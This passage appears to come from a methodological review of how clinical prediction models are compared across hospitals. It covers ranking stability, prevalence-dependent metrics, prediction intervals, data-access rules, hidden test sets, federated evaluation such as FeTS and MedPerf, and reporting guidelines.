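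At each hospital, the algorithms answered ten questions written by experts and ten generated by software. A typical expert question, asked after a patient's first day in intensive care, was whether the patient would develop acute kidney injury within two days. The software created its questions by picking an event and a time span at random, for example whether staff would place a 20-gauge intravenous catheter within a year.

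This produced four rankings by mean AUROC. For every two rankings, Pollet and McDermott counted how many of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve algorithms were in the same order in both. The rankings agreed on 76% to 92% of pairs, compared with about half for random rankings. MEDS-Tab-large, which uses boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), came first in all four, although on the random MIMIC-IV tasks its mean AUROC matched that of a neural network called MOTOR to four decimal places.

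The table gives the results of six of the algorithms on the expert tasks.

| Algorithm | MIMIC-IV, mean AUROC (rank) | NWICU, mean AUROC (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| MEDS-Tab-large | 0.860 (1) | 0.818 (1) |
| MEDS-EIC-AR | 0.833 (2) | 0.797 (2) |
| MOTOR, fine-tuned | 0.832 (3) | 0.723 (6) |
| ICU-XGBoost | 0.805 (6) | 0.759 (3) |
| DuETT | 0.779 (7) | 0.734 (5) |
| BEHRT | 0.605 (12) | 0.563 (12) |

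On these tasks, 59 of the 66 pairs (89%) kept their order between the two hospitals. The lowest agreement, 76%, was between the expert and random tasks at Northwestern, so changing the questions altered the ranking more than changing the hospital did.

These percentages are less reassuring for someone choosing between two good algorithms. The same algorithm came first and the same three came last in every ranking, which fixes the order of more than half of the 66 pairs. Among the eight in between, 21 of 28 pairs (75%) kept their order between hospitals on the expert tasks. Only 13 of the 28 kept their order between the expert and random tasks at Northwestern, which is no better than chance. MOTOR beat ICU-XGBoost by 0.027 on MIMIC-IV and lost to it by 0.036 on NWICU. This may be because MOTOR first learns general patterns from all the records, and Northwestern had only a fourteenth as many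 people to learn from.

The result for boosted trees also depends on the inputs they are given. ICU-XGBoost, which ranked between third and eighth, gives them a short list of clinical measurements. MEDS-Tab-large, which ranked first, gave them almost 6 million features on MIMIC-IV, summarising every code in the records over many time windows.

The algorithm that did better on average at a hospital fairly often did worse on an individual task. On the expert tasks, this happened in 15.2% of comparisons between two algorithms on MIMIC-IV and 16.7% on NWICU, compared with 8.3% and 10.9% on the random tasks. For example, ICU-XGBoost beat MEDS-Tab-large at predicting acute kidney injury at Northwestern, by 0.859 to 0.844, though the test data had only 79 cases and the difference could easily be chance.

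Pollet and McDermott also compared rankings on six expert tasks that existed at both hospitals, such as 30-day readmission. A pair of algorithms ranked in the same order at both hospitals about 80% of the time when the task was the same, and about 72% of the time when the tasks were different. This suggests that some algorithms suit some tasks, and that this carries over between hospitals. Not every such pattern carried over, however. On the random MIMIC-IV tasks, BEHRT scored better the further ahead it had to predict (a rank correlation of 0.81), but at Northwestern the correlation was −0.14.

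Pollet and McDermott used only two datasets, both from American hospitals and both mainly useful for intensive care research, and trained each algorithm once per task. McDermott also helped to create MEDS-Tab and MEDS-EIC-AR, the algorithms in the first two rows of the table. The uniform procedure limits any advantage this gave those two algorithms, but a replication by the makers of a rival algorithm would be useful.

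### Twelve finished models sent to six cohorts

In *BenchX*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) sent finished models instead. They ran 12 networks that mark pancreatic tumours on CT scans, all trained on one public dataset, without adjustment on six cohorts totalling 85,355 scans. They counted a scan as positive if the network marked more than a fixed number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) as tumour.

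The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of the share of tumours found and the share of detections that were correct. Chen and colleagues put the best model's F1 at about 70% to 74% on three of the cohorts and 30% to 35% on the other three, although it was higher in some patient groups. Individual models' F1 varied by more than 30 points between cohorts, and their ranking also changed. VSmTrans was the best network on the E-Coast cohort, but on N-California it found 7% of the tumours on venous-phase scans, which show organs most clearly, and none on scans without contrast dye. MedNeXt did best overall. Chen and colleagues conclude that testing on a single cohort gives unstable rankings.

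Much of this instability could come from F1, because F1 depends on how common the disease is. The published scores imply that about 85% of the E-Coast patients aged 60 to 80 had a tumour, compared with about 10% of the venous-phase scans from N-California. The table shows F1 recalculated from two networks' sensitivity and specificity in that E-Coast age group, as if only 10% of the patients had tumours.

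| Network | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 on E-Coast | F1 if 10% had tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSmTrans | 81.3% | 79.0% | 88.0% | 43.9% |
| MedNeXt | 53.7% | 97.8% | 69.7% | 61.9% |

The order reverses although neither network has changed. False alarms matter much more when few people have a tumour than when nearly everyone does. MedNeXt's real results show the same effect. On venous-phase scans its F1 fell from 71.1% on E-Coast to 57.1% on N-California, while its balanced accuracy rose from 77.1% to 81.4%.

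Prevalence can't explain why VSmTrans missed nearly all the Californian tumours. Its specificity there was 97.6%, so it flagged very few scans of any kind. The fixed voxel count may have been too strict for these scans, in which case a new threshold would recover much of the lost performance. Alternatively, the network may no longer have recognised the tumours. A true AUROC would help separate these explanations, but the column that Chen and colleagues label "AUC" doesn't, because it is the average of sensitivity and specificity at the one threshold.

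Some of the comparisons also rest on very few tumours. The sensitivities for N-California's venous-phase scans are consistent with a sample of about 28 tumours. For Pacific Islander patients in another cohort, every network had a sensitivity of either 0% or 100%, which suggests that there was only one tumour.

### What else changed along with the hospital

Brima and Atemkeng (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability*, also found that the ranking of models changed between datasets. They compared three tree-based methods, a neural network called TabNet, and two foundation models for tables, TabPFN and TabICL, which take labelled examples as input and predict without further training. The foundation models had the best average rank on emergency department records from Beth Israel Deaconess, but XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, led on eICU, a collection of intensive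 care stays from many American hospitals.

The tasks differed as well as the hospitals. The emergency tasks included naming the main diagnosis, while the eICU tasks included predicting length of stay. Brima and Atemkeng also tuned XGBoost for each task but used the foundation models as supplied, so XGBoost may have gained more on some tasks than on others. The study gives good reason to doubt that one family of models always performs best, but it is weak evidence that moving to another hospital changes which one does.

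The results of the three studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pollet and McDermott let every algorithm learn from local patients, averaged over ten tasks and used AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence. Their algorithms also ranged from excellent to nearly useless, and large performance gaps are more likely than small ones to persist at a new hospital. Chen and colleagues did not let algorithms learn from local patients, tested one task at one threshold and used a measure that changes with prevalence. A test of whether the hospital itself changes the ranking would hold the task, labels, measure and tuning effort constant. Pollet and McDermott's six shared tasks come closest to that.

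### What a model loses when it moves

Some kinds of model may lose less performance than others when moved to a new hospital. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, using 122,251 intensive care stays from the University of Chicago, Northwestern and MIMIC-IV. The models used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 12 later outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. The event models were neural networks that learn to predict the next entry in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word.

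| Model | Mean AUROC, same hospital | Mean AUROC, moved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |
| Event model, short training | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.019 |
| Event model, long training | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |

Burkhart and colleagues conclude that event models are much easier to move between hospitals. An event model turns a stay into a list of numbers, and a small classifier turns those numbers into a risk of death. According to their description, they fitted that classifier on training patients from each dataset, which appears to include the hospital where they then ran the test, but they did not refit the moved LightGBM model on local patients. Part of the gap between 0.079 and 0.025 may therefore come from local labels and part from a better model. Fitting LightGBM's final step on the same local patients would have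 shown how much each contributed.

A hospital with enough labelled patients to fit the classifier could also train LightGBM itself, with a mean AUROC of 0.793, slightly better than the moved event model's 0.785. The moved model is more attractive to a hospital with little data. Burkhart and colleagues estimate that locally trained event models catch up with shared ones after about 3,000 patients.

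In the same experiment, when each hospital trained its own models, the event model with long training beat LightGBM by 0.014 in Chicago, 0.016 at Northwestern and 0.021 on MIMIC-IV. This seems to contradict Pollet and McDermott, who used data from two of the same institutions and found that boosted trees beat every neural network. But Burkhart and colleagues gave LightGBM counts of 1,344 kinds of entry rather than millions of features. Describing either experiment as a comparison of boosted trees with neural networks leaves out too much to predict the result of the next one.

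### Two scores from different patients

Comparing models across hospitals also requires testing both models on the same patients within each hospital. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this goes wrong. Its models estimate whether an antibiotic will work against the bacteria in a patient's sample before the laboratory finishes testing it. The study used 7.5 million test results from four American academic centres, partly to test whether training on data from all four is better than training on Stanford's alone.

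Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested the Stanford model on the full cohort from Mass General Brigham in Boston, because it hadn't trained on any of those patients. The pooled model had trained on some of them, so they tested it only on the fifth they had set aside. Across 23 combinations of antibiotic, sample type and care setting, the median test set had 18,869 cultures for the Stanford model and 3,729 for the pooled one. The researchers say this comparison can't measure the gain from pooling.

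The set-aside patients were a random sample, so they shouldn't be systematically easier, but they could be easier or harder by chance. If 500 of 3,700 cultures are resistant, an AUROC of 0.72 is uncertain by about 0.026 either way. Because the two scores come from different patients, little of that error cancels out when they are compared. Scoring the Stanford model again on only the set-aside fifth would have fixed this with very little extra work.

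The same project has a second, systematic mismatch. The researchers tested their 24 Stanford-only models on later patients than those in training, but they trained and tested their 23 pooled models on patients from the same period. In 21 matched checks, splitting by date lowered AUROC by about 0.04. Comparing the two groups of models directly could therefore make pooling appear to raise AUROC by about 0.04 even if it had no effect.

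The pooled scores also don't measure performance at a new hospital, because all four centres contributed training data. The team ran a cleaner test by leaving Mass General Brigham out of training and scoring every strategy on the same cultures there. But it had also used scores from that centre to choose among the pooled versions, so even this result may be slightly optimistic.

### An interval for the next hospital

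Suppose five hospitals avoid all these problems. Each retrains A and B and tests both on the same local patients. B's accuracy minus A's is +0.03, +0.02, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.02 at the five hospitals. The average difference is 0.006 and the standard deviation is 0.021.

The standard error of the average is 0.021 / √5, or 0.0093. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. The 95% interval for B's average lead is −0.020 to 0.032.

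That interval describes the average over hospitals like these five. The manager of a sixth hospital wants to know B's lead there, which will differ from the average as it did at the first five. The standard deviation for predicting that lead is 0.021 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.023, and multiplying by 2.78 gives 0.063. The 95% prediction interval for the sixth hospital runs from −0.057 to 0.069, and B has roughly a 60% chance of being the better method there.

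Adding hospitals narrows the interval for the average lead much more than the interval for the next hospital. If 50 hospitals had the same average and spread, the first interval would run from about 0 to 0.012, and researchers could reasonably report that B is better on average. The second would still run from −0.036 to 0.048, because B's lead really does vary between hospitals.

This calculation treats each measured lead as exact. If every hospital tested 500 patients, each lead would have a standard error of about 0.013, as in the earlier comparison of A and B, so some of the spread between hospitals would be due to chance. Without that part, the standard deviation of the true leads would be about 0.016, and the interval for the true lead at the sixth hospital would narrow to about −0.046 to 0.058.

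With very few hospitals, the interval becomes so wide that it is almost useless. If only the first two hospitals had taken part, with leads of 0.03 and 0.02, the multiplier would be 12.7 and the interval for a third hospital would run from −0.085 to 0.135. The restriction to two datasets therefore greatly limits what Pollet and McDermott can conclude about other hospitals. Burkhart and colleagues' three leads over LightGBM were unusually consistent, and they give an interval of −0.001 to 0.035 for a fourth hospital. All these intervals assume that the next hospital resembles those already tested, but a small rural hospital may not resemble three large academic centres.

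### Should local tests replace external validation?

Youssef and colleagues doubt that any model can work equally well everywhere, and they want each hospital to run its own repeated tests in place of external validation. They add that a model's benefit depends on what staff do after an alert, which an outside dataset can't show. They also say that software companies routinely monitor and retrain models after release.

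Others had already criticized the idea of a universal model. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argued that demanding generalisability too broadly can make researchers overlook clinically useful systems. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argued that patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so no model is permanently validated. But they recommend more and better validation studies that measure how much performance varies. This is close to asking for the prediction interval above, and it requires data from many hospitals.

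Local validation should not entirely replace external validation, mainly because one hospital has few patients. If a silent trial includes 40 patients with sepsis and the model flags 32 of them, its sensitivity is 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.90. That may be precise enough to reject a terrible model but not to choose between two decent ones, and it provides almost no information about smaller groups of patients. Youssef and colleagues write that local validation can robustly assess fairness, but this is doubtful for most hospitals.

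A hospital can't run every sepsis model on the market in silent mode, and results from other hospitals are the obvious way to choose which ones to try. Those results remain useful after the local test. Suppose the sixth hospital tests A and B on 500 of its own patients and finds that B leads by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.013. Weighting this result and the five earlier ones by their precision gives a best estimate of about 0.015. The local test gets most of the weight, but the other hospitals' results pull the estimate down a little, rightly, since B's lead was usually small there.

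Youssef and colleagues make a stronger case for repeating local tests. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found a loss of 0.04 when they tested on later patients, which suggests that a good result, local or external, goes out of date. If a vendor tunes its model to each hospital, external results for the untuned version also don't describe the model that the hospital will use. Hospitals should therefore require a local test before using a model and repeat it later, and external validation should help them decide which models to test.

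### Which design supports which claim

| Study design | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Train A and B on one dataset and test both on the same held-out patients | B is the better method for this task on this dataset | B is the better method at other hospitals |
| Retrain A and B at several hospitals, with the same task and measure | B is better on average, and its lead varies by a stated amount | A finished copy of B will work at a hospital that doesn't retrain it |
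| Send finished copies of A and B, unchanged, to several hospitals | B is the better product at these hospitals, at the thresholds tested | B is the better method where each hospital can retrain |
| Send a pretrained model and fit its last step on local patients | The pretrained part is useful to a hospital with labelled data | The model works without local labels |
| Pool several hospitals' data for training and test on held-out patients from the same hospitals | The model works at the hospitals that contributed | The model works at a new hospital |
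| Leave out each hospital in turn, train on the rest and test on the one left out | The method produces models that work at new hospitals similar to these | The final model, trained on all of them, will reach a particular score at a given hospital |
| Score A and B on different patients from the same hospital | Each model has roughly its reported score on its own test patients | The difference between the scores comes from the models |
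| Run one product in silent mode at one hospital | The product works on this hospital's current patients | The product works elsewhere, or will still work here in two years |

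## Access rules, hidden test sets and testing inside hospitals

Most designs in that table need patients from more than one hospital. To compare A and B at a second hospital, the two pneumonia teams have to obtain its X-rays or persuade it to run their models. Privacy law and the hospital's own rules determine which of these is possible and how long it takes.

### Consent, privacy law and re-identification

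American privacy law lets a hospital share records without each patient's permission if it first removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates, or if an expert judges the risk of identifying anyone to be very small. An ethics board can also waive the need for consent for a particular study. In the European Union, replacing names with codes is usually not enough, because the records generally remain personal data as long as someone holds the key to the codes.

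Removing names doesn't make patients anonymous, because a combination of ordinary details can single out one person. If a dataset contains only one 79-year-old African American woman, anyone who knows she took part can find her record. Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets*, measured this risk in 70 datasets that their holders considered anonymised or de-identified. They grouped participants with the same age, sex and other identifying details. One of their scores was 1 divided by the size of the smallest group, so a smallest group of three gives a score of 0.33.

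The average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.91, depending on the formula. These scores are high, but Rodriguez and colleagues did not try to identify anyone, and a real intruder would rarely know every detail that the formulas use.

### What users of MIMIC-IV agree to

Credentialed access to MIMIC-IV is among the easier kinds to get. Applicants must complete the training and sign the agreement, and students and postdocs must also name a supervisor as a reference. According to the MIMIC website, approval may take several business days. It has probably taken longer since June 2026, when PhysioNet warned in its *2026 News* (2026) of "significant delays" after staffing changes in the group that reviews applications.

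Under PhysioNet's licence, users promise not to share access with anyone and to use the data only for scientific research. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell developers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the data. A model can memorise parts of its training records, so publishing it could disclose them. Under these rules, an outsider needs credentials to obtain a model trained on MIMIC-IV, even to test it on their own patients.

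Users also may not paste MIMIC notes into a chatbot. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) explains that the agreement prohibits sending the data to third parties through an API, the interface that lets programs use an online model. The notice still sets conditions for researchers who use cloud services. The service must not keep the data, train on them or let its staff read them, and researchers should avoid any service whose practices they can't fully verify. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally. Its earlier notice, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), suggested particular commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI with human review switched off. The 2025 notice endorses none and makes researchers responsible for complying.

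These terms affect which language models can be compared. Researchers can run an open model on their own computers, but a model available only online requires a zero-retention arrangement that a small academic group may not have. A ranking on MIMIC notes may therefore leave out the strongest models.

### Limits by country

Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela lost access to NIH's controlled-access repositories on 4 April 2025. According to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*, an NIH spokesperson said the agency was also ending projects already under way.

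PhysioNet introduced its own restrictions to comply with a US Department of Justice rule on transfers of sensitive personal data. According to PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025), it blocks certain controlled-access datasets for people who connect from the same six countries or have affiliations there.

NIH (2025) has since set common security and access standards for its repositories where federal employees decide who gets access. The last of these standards took effect in February 2026. PhysioNet doesn't appear to be covered, because its own research group reviews applications. NIH (2025) also proposed in December 2025 to revise its genomic data policy to remove overlaps with these standards.

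These limits do not apply to open downloads such as the NIH chest X-rays. A team in Boston can rerun a Beijing team's result on those X-rays, but the Beijing team may be unable to rerun a Boston result on controlled data. Some trained models are also restricted. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* allows approved users to build generative models on controlled genomic data if NIH approves the use. They may share those models only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep them after the project closes. Anyone who later doubts a published score would have to train the model again.

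### How long researchers wait

Rodriguez and colleagues recorded how long they waited for each trial dataset. The 31 open datasets took 8 days on average, with a median of 0. The 39 controlled ones took 270 days on average, with a median of 238. Nine of their 86 requests failed. In five cases the holder did not accept their reason for wanting the data, in three the dataset was listed but not ready, and one holder never replied.

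The true average wait for controlled data may be longer, because the researchers gave up on journal datasets that needed a signed agreement when their university's contracts department became a bottleneck. Agreements are also inflexible. One repository supplied a study without individual patient data, and replacing it would have required a new agreement, so the researchers settled for four datasets instead of five. They requested trial data in 2021 and 2022, so their figures are only a rough guide to the wait for hospital images today.

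Linked hospital records can take much longer to obtain. *The Road to Hell Winds on* (Taylor, Pagel and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of congenital heart disease that combined several national datasets in England. Setting up the first study took 39 documents for 11 regulators, and its final dataset arrived two and a half years after the study started. Its data have cost £55,650 so far. The second study reused the first one's data with some additions. The researchers expected this to be simpler, but permission took 1 year and 10 months, and the remaining data took another 18 months.

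The pandemic caused part of the delay, and errors caused some of the rest. Three of nine data extracts arrived without details the researchers had requested, and correcting one took 17 months. This is one team's experience with an unusually complicated kind of study, but *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* also describes approvals that often take many months because each data holder may have its own committee. Each may also charge its own fees.

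Such delays are especially damaging in AI research. By the time a team receives data it requested two years earlier, developers will probably have replaced the models it planned to compare.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union is building a common route to health data for research, on a timetable set out in the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, and the Commission has until March 2027 to adopt several of the detailed rules. The rules on research use apply from March 2029 for most kinds of data, including electronic health records, and from March 2031 for the rest, such as genomic data. Countries outside the EU can apply to join the system from March 2035.

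Researchers will need a permit from a health data access body and will have to work in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system from which nobody can download personal data. They will get pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names, only if anonymised data are insufficient for their purpose. Outsiders who want to check a published score will also need a permit and will have to run the model inside the secure environment.

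Patients can opt out, although authorities may still use their data for certain public purposes. If the people who opt out are younger or healthier, the remaining records will have a different case mix from the hospital's patients.

### What 249 imaging challenges made available

Many researchers avoid these procedures by using data from a challenge, a competition in which organisers set a task, supply data and rank the entries. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 tasks from 249 challenges held between 2018 and 2023. Thirty observers recorded the details from websites, papers and design documents.

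About 70% of the tasks used data from the United States, 16% from China and 1% from Africa. The typical task used images from one centre and two devices. MRI was the most common type of image, used in 35% of tasks. Ultrasound was rare, although older Americans have ultrasound scans more than three times as often as MRI scans. A typical challenge result therefore reflects one centre's patients, and the ranking may not hold at another centre.

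Organisers made 81% of the datasets public, but required registration for 38% and their own approval for 20%. Approval can become impossible to get if the researcher who managed the data has left the institution.

Reinke and colleagues found some licensing inconsistency in 80% of the 398 tasks with standard or interpretable licensing information. That figure exaggerates the problem, because it includes the third of tasks that required registration under a restrictive licence, which they accept can be legal and justified. The more serious faults were conflicting licences for the same data in different places (20%), no licence at all (16%) and a licence for data that nobody could still obtain (8%). Another 18% had a clause against "derivative" works, and lawyers have not settled whether a trained model is one. Reinke and colleagues worked from public documents without a legal review of each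 case, so they call the worst cases only "potentially" non-compliant.

Organisers often documented their tasks too poorly for readers to judge a result. They adequately explained how they had split the data in only 19% of tasks, so in most of the others readers could not rule out that some patients appeared in both the training and test sets. They did not report the scanners or other devices used in 43% of tasks, the criteria for including patients in 50%, or how much annotators disagreed in 74%.

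### Who holds the data, the model and the score

When the data can't leave the hospital, researchers can move the model instead. Three arrangements do this in different ways.

| Arrangement | Data | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark, for comparison | The team has a copy | The team keeps it | The team calculates it, and others can repeat the calculation |
| Hidden test set | An organiser holds the test data | The organiser receives a copy | The organiser calculates it and publishes a ranking |
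| Model sent to one data holder | The hospital keeps them, or controls a secure copy | The hospital, or someone acting for it, receives a copy | The hospital or its agent returns it to the team |
| Federated evaluation | Each hospital keeps its own | Every hospital receives a copy | Each hospital calculates its own, and a coordinator combines them |

### Hidden test sets and repeated submissions

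Suppose the second hospital gives 500 labelled X-rays to an organiser. The two pneumonia teams train on public data and submit their models. The organiser runs both models on the same 500 X-rays and returns only the scores, so the comparison is paired and neither team can train on the test images.

Many challenges have used a weaker version, in which the organiser gives out the test images without labels and teams send back their answers. A team could have a radiologist label the images by hand. Reinke and colleagues found that until 2021, more than 70% of tasks each year required only answers, but that by 2023, 75% required the algorithm or its code.

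Repeated submissions can reveal the hidden labels. Suppose a team submits B's answers and learns that 445 of 500 are correct. It changes one answer and submits again. If the score rises to 446, the new answer was right, and if it falls to 444, the old one was. With nine submissions, the team can check eight images this way. If it picks images on which A and B disagree, B will be wrong on about 44% of them, so the team will correct three or four answers and gain about 0.007 in accuracy without improving the model. The median gain claimed in MICCAI papers was 0.01.

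Organisers can make this harder by rounding the scores, capping the number of submissions and ranking teams on a second test set used only once. If teams must submit models instead of answers, they never see the test images, so they can't easily target individual ones. They can still submit many versions and keep the one that scores best by chance, which is the problem of test-set reuse described earlier.

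However, capping submissions makes mistakes in the challenge itself harder to find. The PhysioNet Challenge of 2026, on predicting cognitive impairment from sleep recordings, began with an unofficial phase in which organisers asked teams to "enter early and often" and look for quirks in the data and the scoring. These trial entries do not count, because a separate official phase follows.

Hidden test sets tend to be small. The median classification task had 200 test cases, while the experiments on confidence intervals described earlier typically needed about 250 to estimate a model's score to within 0.05. Only 31% of the challenges allowed late submissions, so the developers of a newer method often can't test it on the hidden set, whereas anyone can run it on a public one.

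Everyone also has to trust the organiser, who could favour one entry or make a mistake that outsiders cannot find. The risk is greater when organisers enter their own models, as Campanella and colleagues did in their live benchmark. Teams also take a risk by giving the organiser their code.

### The DREAM mammography challenge

In the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge of 2016 and 2017, participants could not download or view even the training images. Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health care provider, supplied 144,231 screening examinations from 85,580 women on that condition (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*).

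1. Each team packed its algorithm in a container, a file with all the software needed to run it, and submitted it to the organisers.
2. The organisers' system ran the container in a secure cloud, where it could train on half of the American data.
3. The system scored the trained model on another 20% of the data and posted the result on a public leaderboard. Each team could have at most nine submissions scored.
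4. For the final ranking, the organisers used the remaining 30%, which came from 25,657 women, 283 of whom had cancer.
5. They then ran the 20 best algorithms on 166,578 examinations from 68,008 women in Sweden, supplied by the Karolinska Institute. No algorithm had trained on these.

Of 126 teams, 31 reached the final ranking. Their median AUROC was 0.611, not far above chance, and the best was 0.855. Letting the algorithms use earlier mammograms and clinical information raised the best score only to 0.858.

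Schaffter and colleagues compared the algorithms with radiologists by setting each algorithm's threshold so that it found the same share of cancers as the radiologists, 85.9%. At that threshold, the best algorithm's specificity was 68.5%. Among 1,000 women, 11 of them with cancer, it would recall about 310 healthy women for more tests. American radiologists recall 90 to 100 women per 1,000, of whom about 95%, or roughly 90, turn out not to have cancer. The algorithm would therefore raise more than three times as many false alarms. No single algorithm matched the radiologists.

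Schaffter and colleagues combined the eight best algorithms, which raised the AUROC to 0.895. Adding the radiologist's original decision to the combination gave a higher specificity than the radiologist alone, which suggests the algorithms' output contained information the radiologist had missed. But the researchers combined the decisions afterwards by formula, without showing any radiologist the algorithms' output, so the result doesn't show how radiologists would respond to it.

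In Sweden, the best algorithm's AUROC was 0.903. The higher score may reflect easier cases, since the Swedish women were younger and more of their cancers were invasive (87%, against 71% in the American test set). The 20 algorithms ranked in almost the same order in both countries, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found unstable rankings among pancreatic tumour networks. The DREAM ranking may have been stable partly because 1.1% of women had cancer in both countries, a biopsy within a year settled the label in both, and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The algorithms also differed greatly in quality, which makes a ranking more likely to hold on new data.

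The algorithms from the DREAM challenge are now far out of date, but Reinke and colleagues trace a commercial product, MammoScreen, back to the challenge. American regulators have cleared MammoScreen for clinical use.

Because the organisers had the teams' models, they could also run them on the Swedish data without asking the teams for anything more. They could not have done this if the teams had submitted only predictions for the American women.

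The arrangement has practical weaknesses. Teams that can't see the images can't easily notice problems such as the emergency department X-rays at Mount Sinai that the archive stored with black and white reversed. Error messages would help, but a badly or maliciously written container could copy patient details into them, so the data holder has to restrict the output that teams receive. Training also needs powerful computers. IBM and Amazon donated computing power for DREAM, but few hospitals could count on the same help.

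### Federated evaluation and the tumour segmentation challenge

One data holder can provide evidence about only a few sites. The pneumonia teams could use federated evaluation, which sends the same models to many hospitals.

1. A coordinator fixes the task, the labelling instructions and the scoring program.
2. Each hospital selects its patients, converts the X-rays to a common format and labels them.
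3. The coordinator sends every hospital identical copies of A and B.
4. Each hospital runs both on its own computers and scores them.
5. Staff check that the results identify no patient, and send them back.

The best-known example is the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, in which models outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The first edition, in 2021, covered federated evaluation and federated training, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' data. *OpenFL* explains that the challenge was set up because competition data usually come from a few institutions under very controlled conditions, so even a winning algorithm's performance on ordinary clinical scans often remains unclear.

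The evaluation covered 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Zenk, Baid and colleagues report in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) that the models generalised well on average but failed on some of the data. An average can hide such failures. A model with a Dice score of 0.90 at 30 sites and 0.40 at the other two averages 0.87, so it ranks above a model that scores 0.86 everywhere. The coordinator should therefore publish the results for each site, which other hospitals also need to estimate how well a model might work for them.

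Later editions have been smaller. According to *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, the 2024 challenge had six teams, and the best method's Dice scores were 0.73 to 0.76 for three parts of the tumour. That edition compared federated training methods, so the scores don't show what the best segmentation models can do.

**Labels.** Hospitals may draw the same tumour differently. If a model outlines a spherical tumour with a radius of 20 mm exactly as the first hospital's experts do, its Dice score there is 1. If the second hospital's experts draw the edge 2 mm further out, the same outline scores 0.86. The coordinator can't see the images, so it can't easily tell whether a low score comes from different labelling or a weak model. One solution is to have every hospital label the same few public scans first and compare the outlines.

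Running all 41 models at all 32 sites would take 1,312 runs. If each model took five minutes per patient, a site with 100 patients and one suitable graphics processor would need about two weeks of continuous computing. Sites that can't manage this may run only the smaller models. The models' average scores would then cover different sets of sites, so differences between them could reflect the difficulty of the hospitals' data as well as the quality of the models.

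If each hospital returns only the accuracies of A and B, the coordinator can't run a paired test. Each hospital should therefore also return the four counts from the two-by-two table of A's and B's correct and incorrect answers, which disclose almost nothing about individuals unless the groups are tiny. The coordinator can't calculate a pooled AUROC without the patients' individual scores, but this matters little because a model can raise its pooled AUROC by recognising the hospital, as Zech and colleagues showed.

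A hospital could run the wrong version of a model or leave out scans on which it crashed, and the coordinator might not notice. Running the model on a small public sample for which its outputs are already known catches a wrong version. To reveal missing scans, each hospital has to report how many patients it started with and how many it scored.

MedPerf, an open platform from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, provides software for this process, and the FeTS organisers used it for the 41 models. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* also describes four academic pilot studies, whose tasks included outlining the pancreas and recognising the stage of an operation. The challenge and pilots show that the software can handle different tasks at many sites, but not that hospitals would use it routinely without a research project paying for the staff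 and computers.

### Models that can't be sent into a hospital

All three arrangements require a copy of the model, but many leading language models are available only as an online service. To test one, the hospital has to send its records out, which these arrangements were supposed to avoid. MedPerf's developers ran experiments in the cloud as a step towards benchmarking such models.

A hospital can sometimes use a copy of the model in a cloud environment that it manages, as Yale did with GPT-4.1. It can also limit testing to patients whose data it may release, which has the drawbacks already seen in the Beijing heart study. Otherwise it has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the records.

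The developer can also change the model behind the service. If the hospital tests it in March and the developer updates it in June, the March score describes a model that may no longer be available, so the hospital should record the exact version and repeat the test after an update. The developer could train the next version on the test records, even if they identify nobody, so the test set stays hidden only if the service deletes the questions after answering them.

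## Reporting standards and what they require

A reader who can't obtain the test data or run the model has to judge a score from the published paper. Several reporting guidelines list the facts that authors should include to make this possible. Many journals ask authors to submit a completed checklist with the paper.

### Which guideline covers which study

TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues, covers studies that develop or test a model for estimating a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. Its 27 items, some with several parts, apply to both regression and neural networks. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare an AI test's answers with a trusted diagnosis. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items relative to a 2015 checklist for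 diagnostic tests in general.

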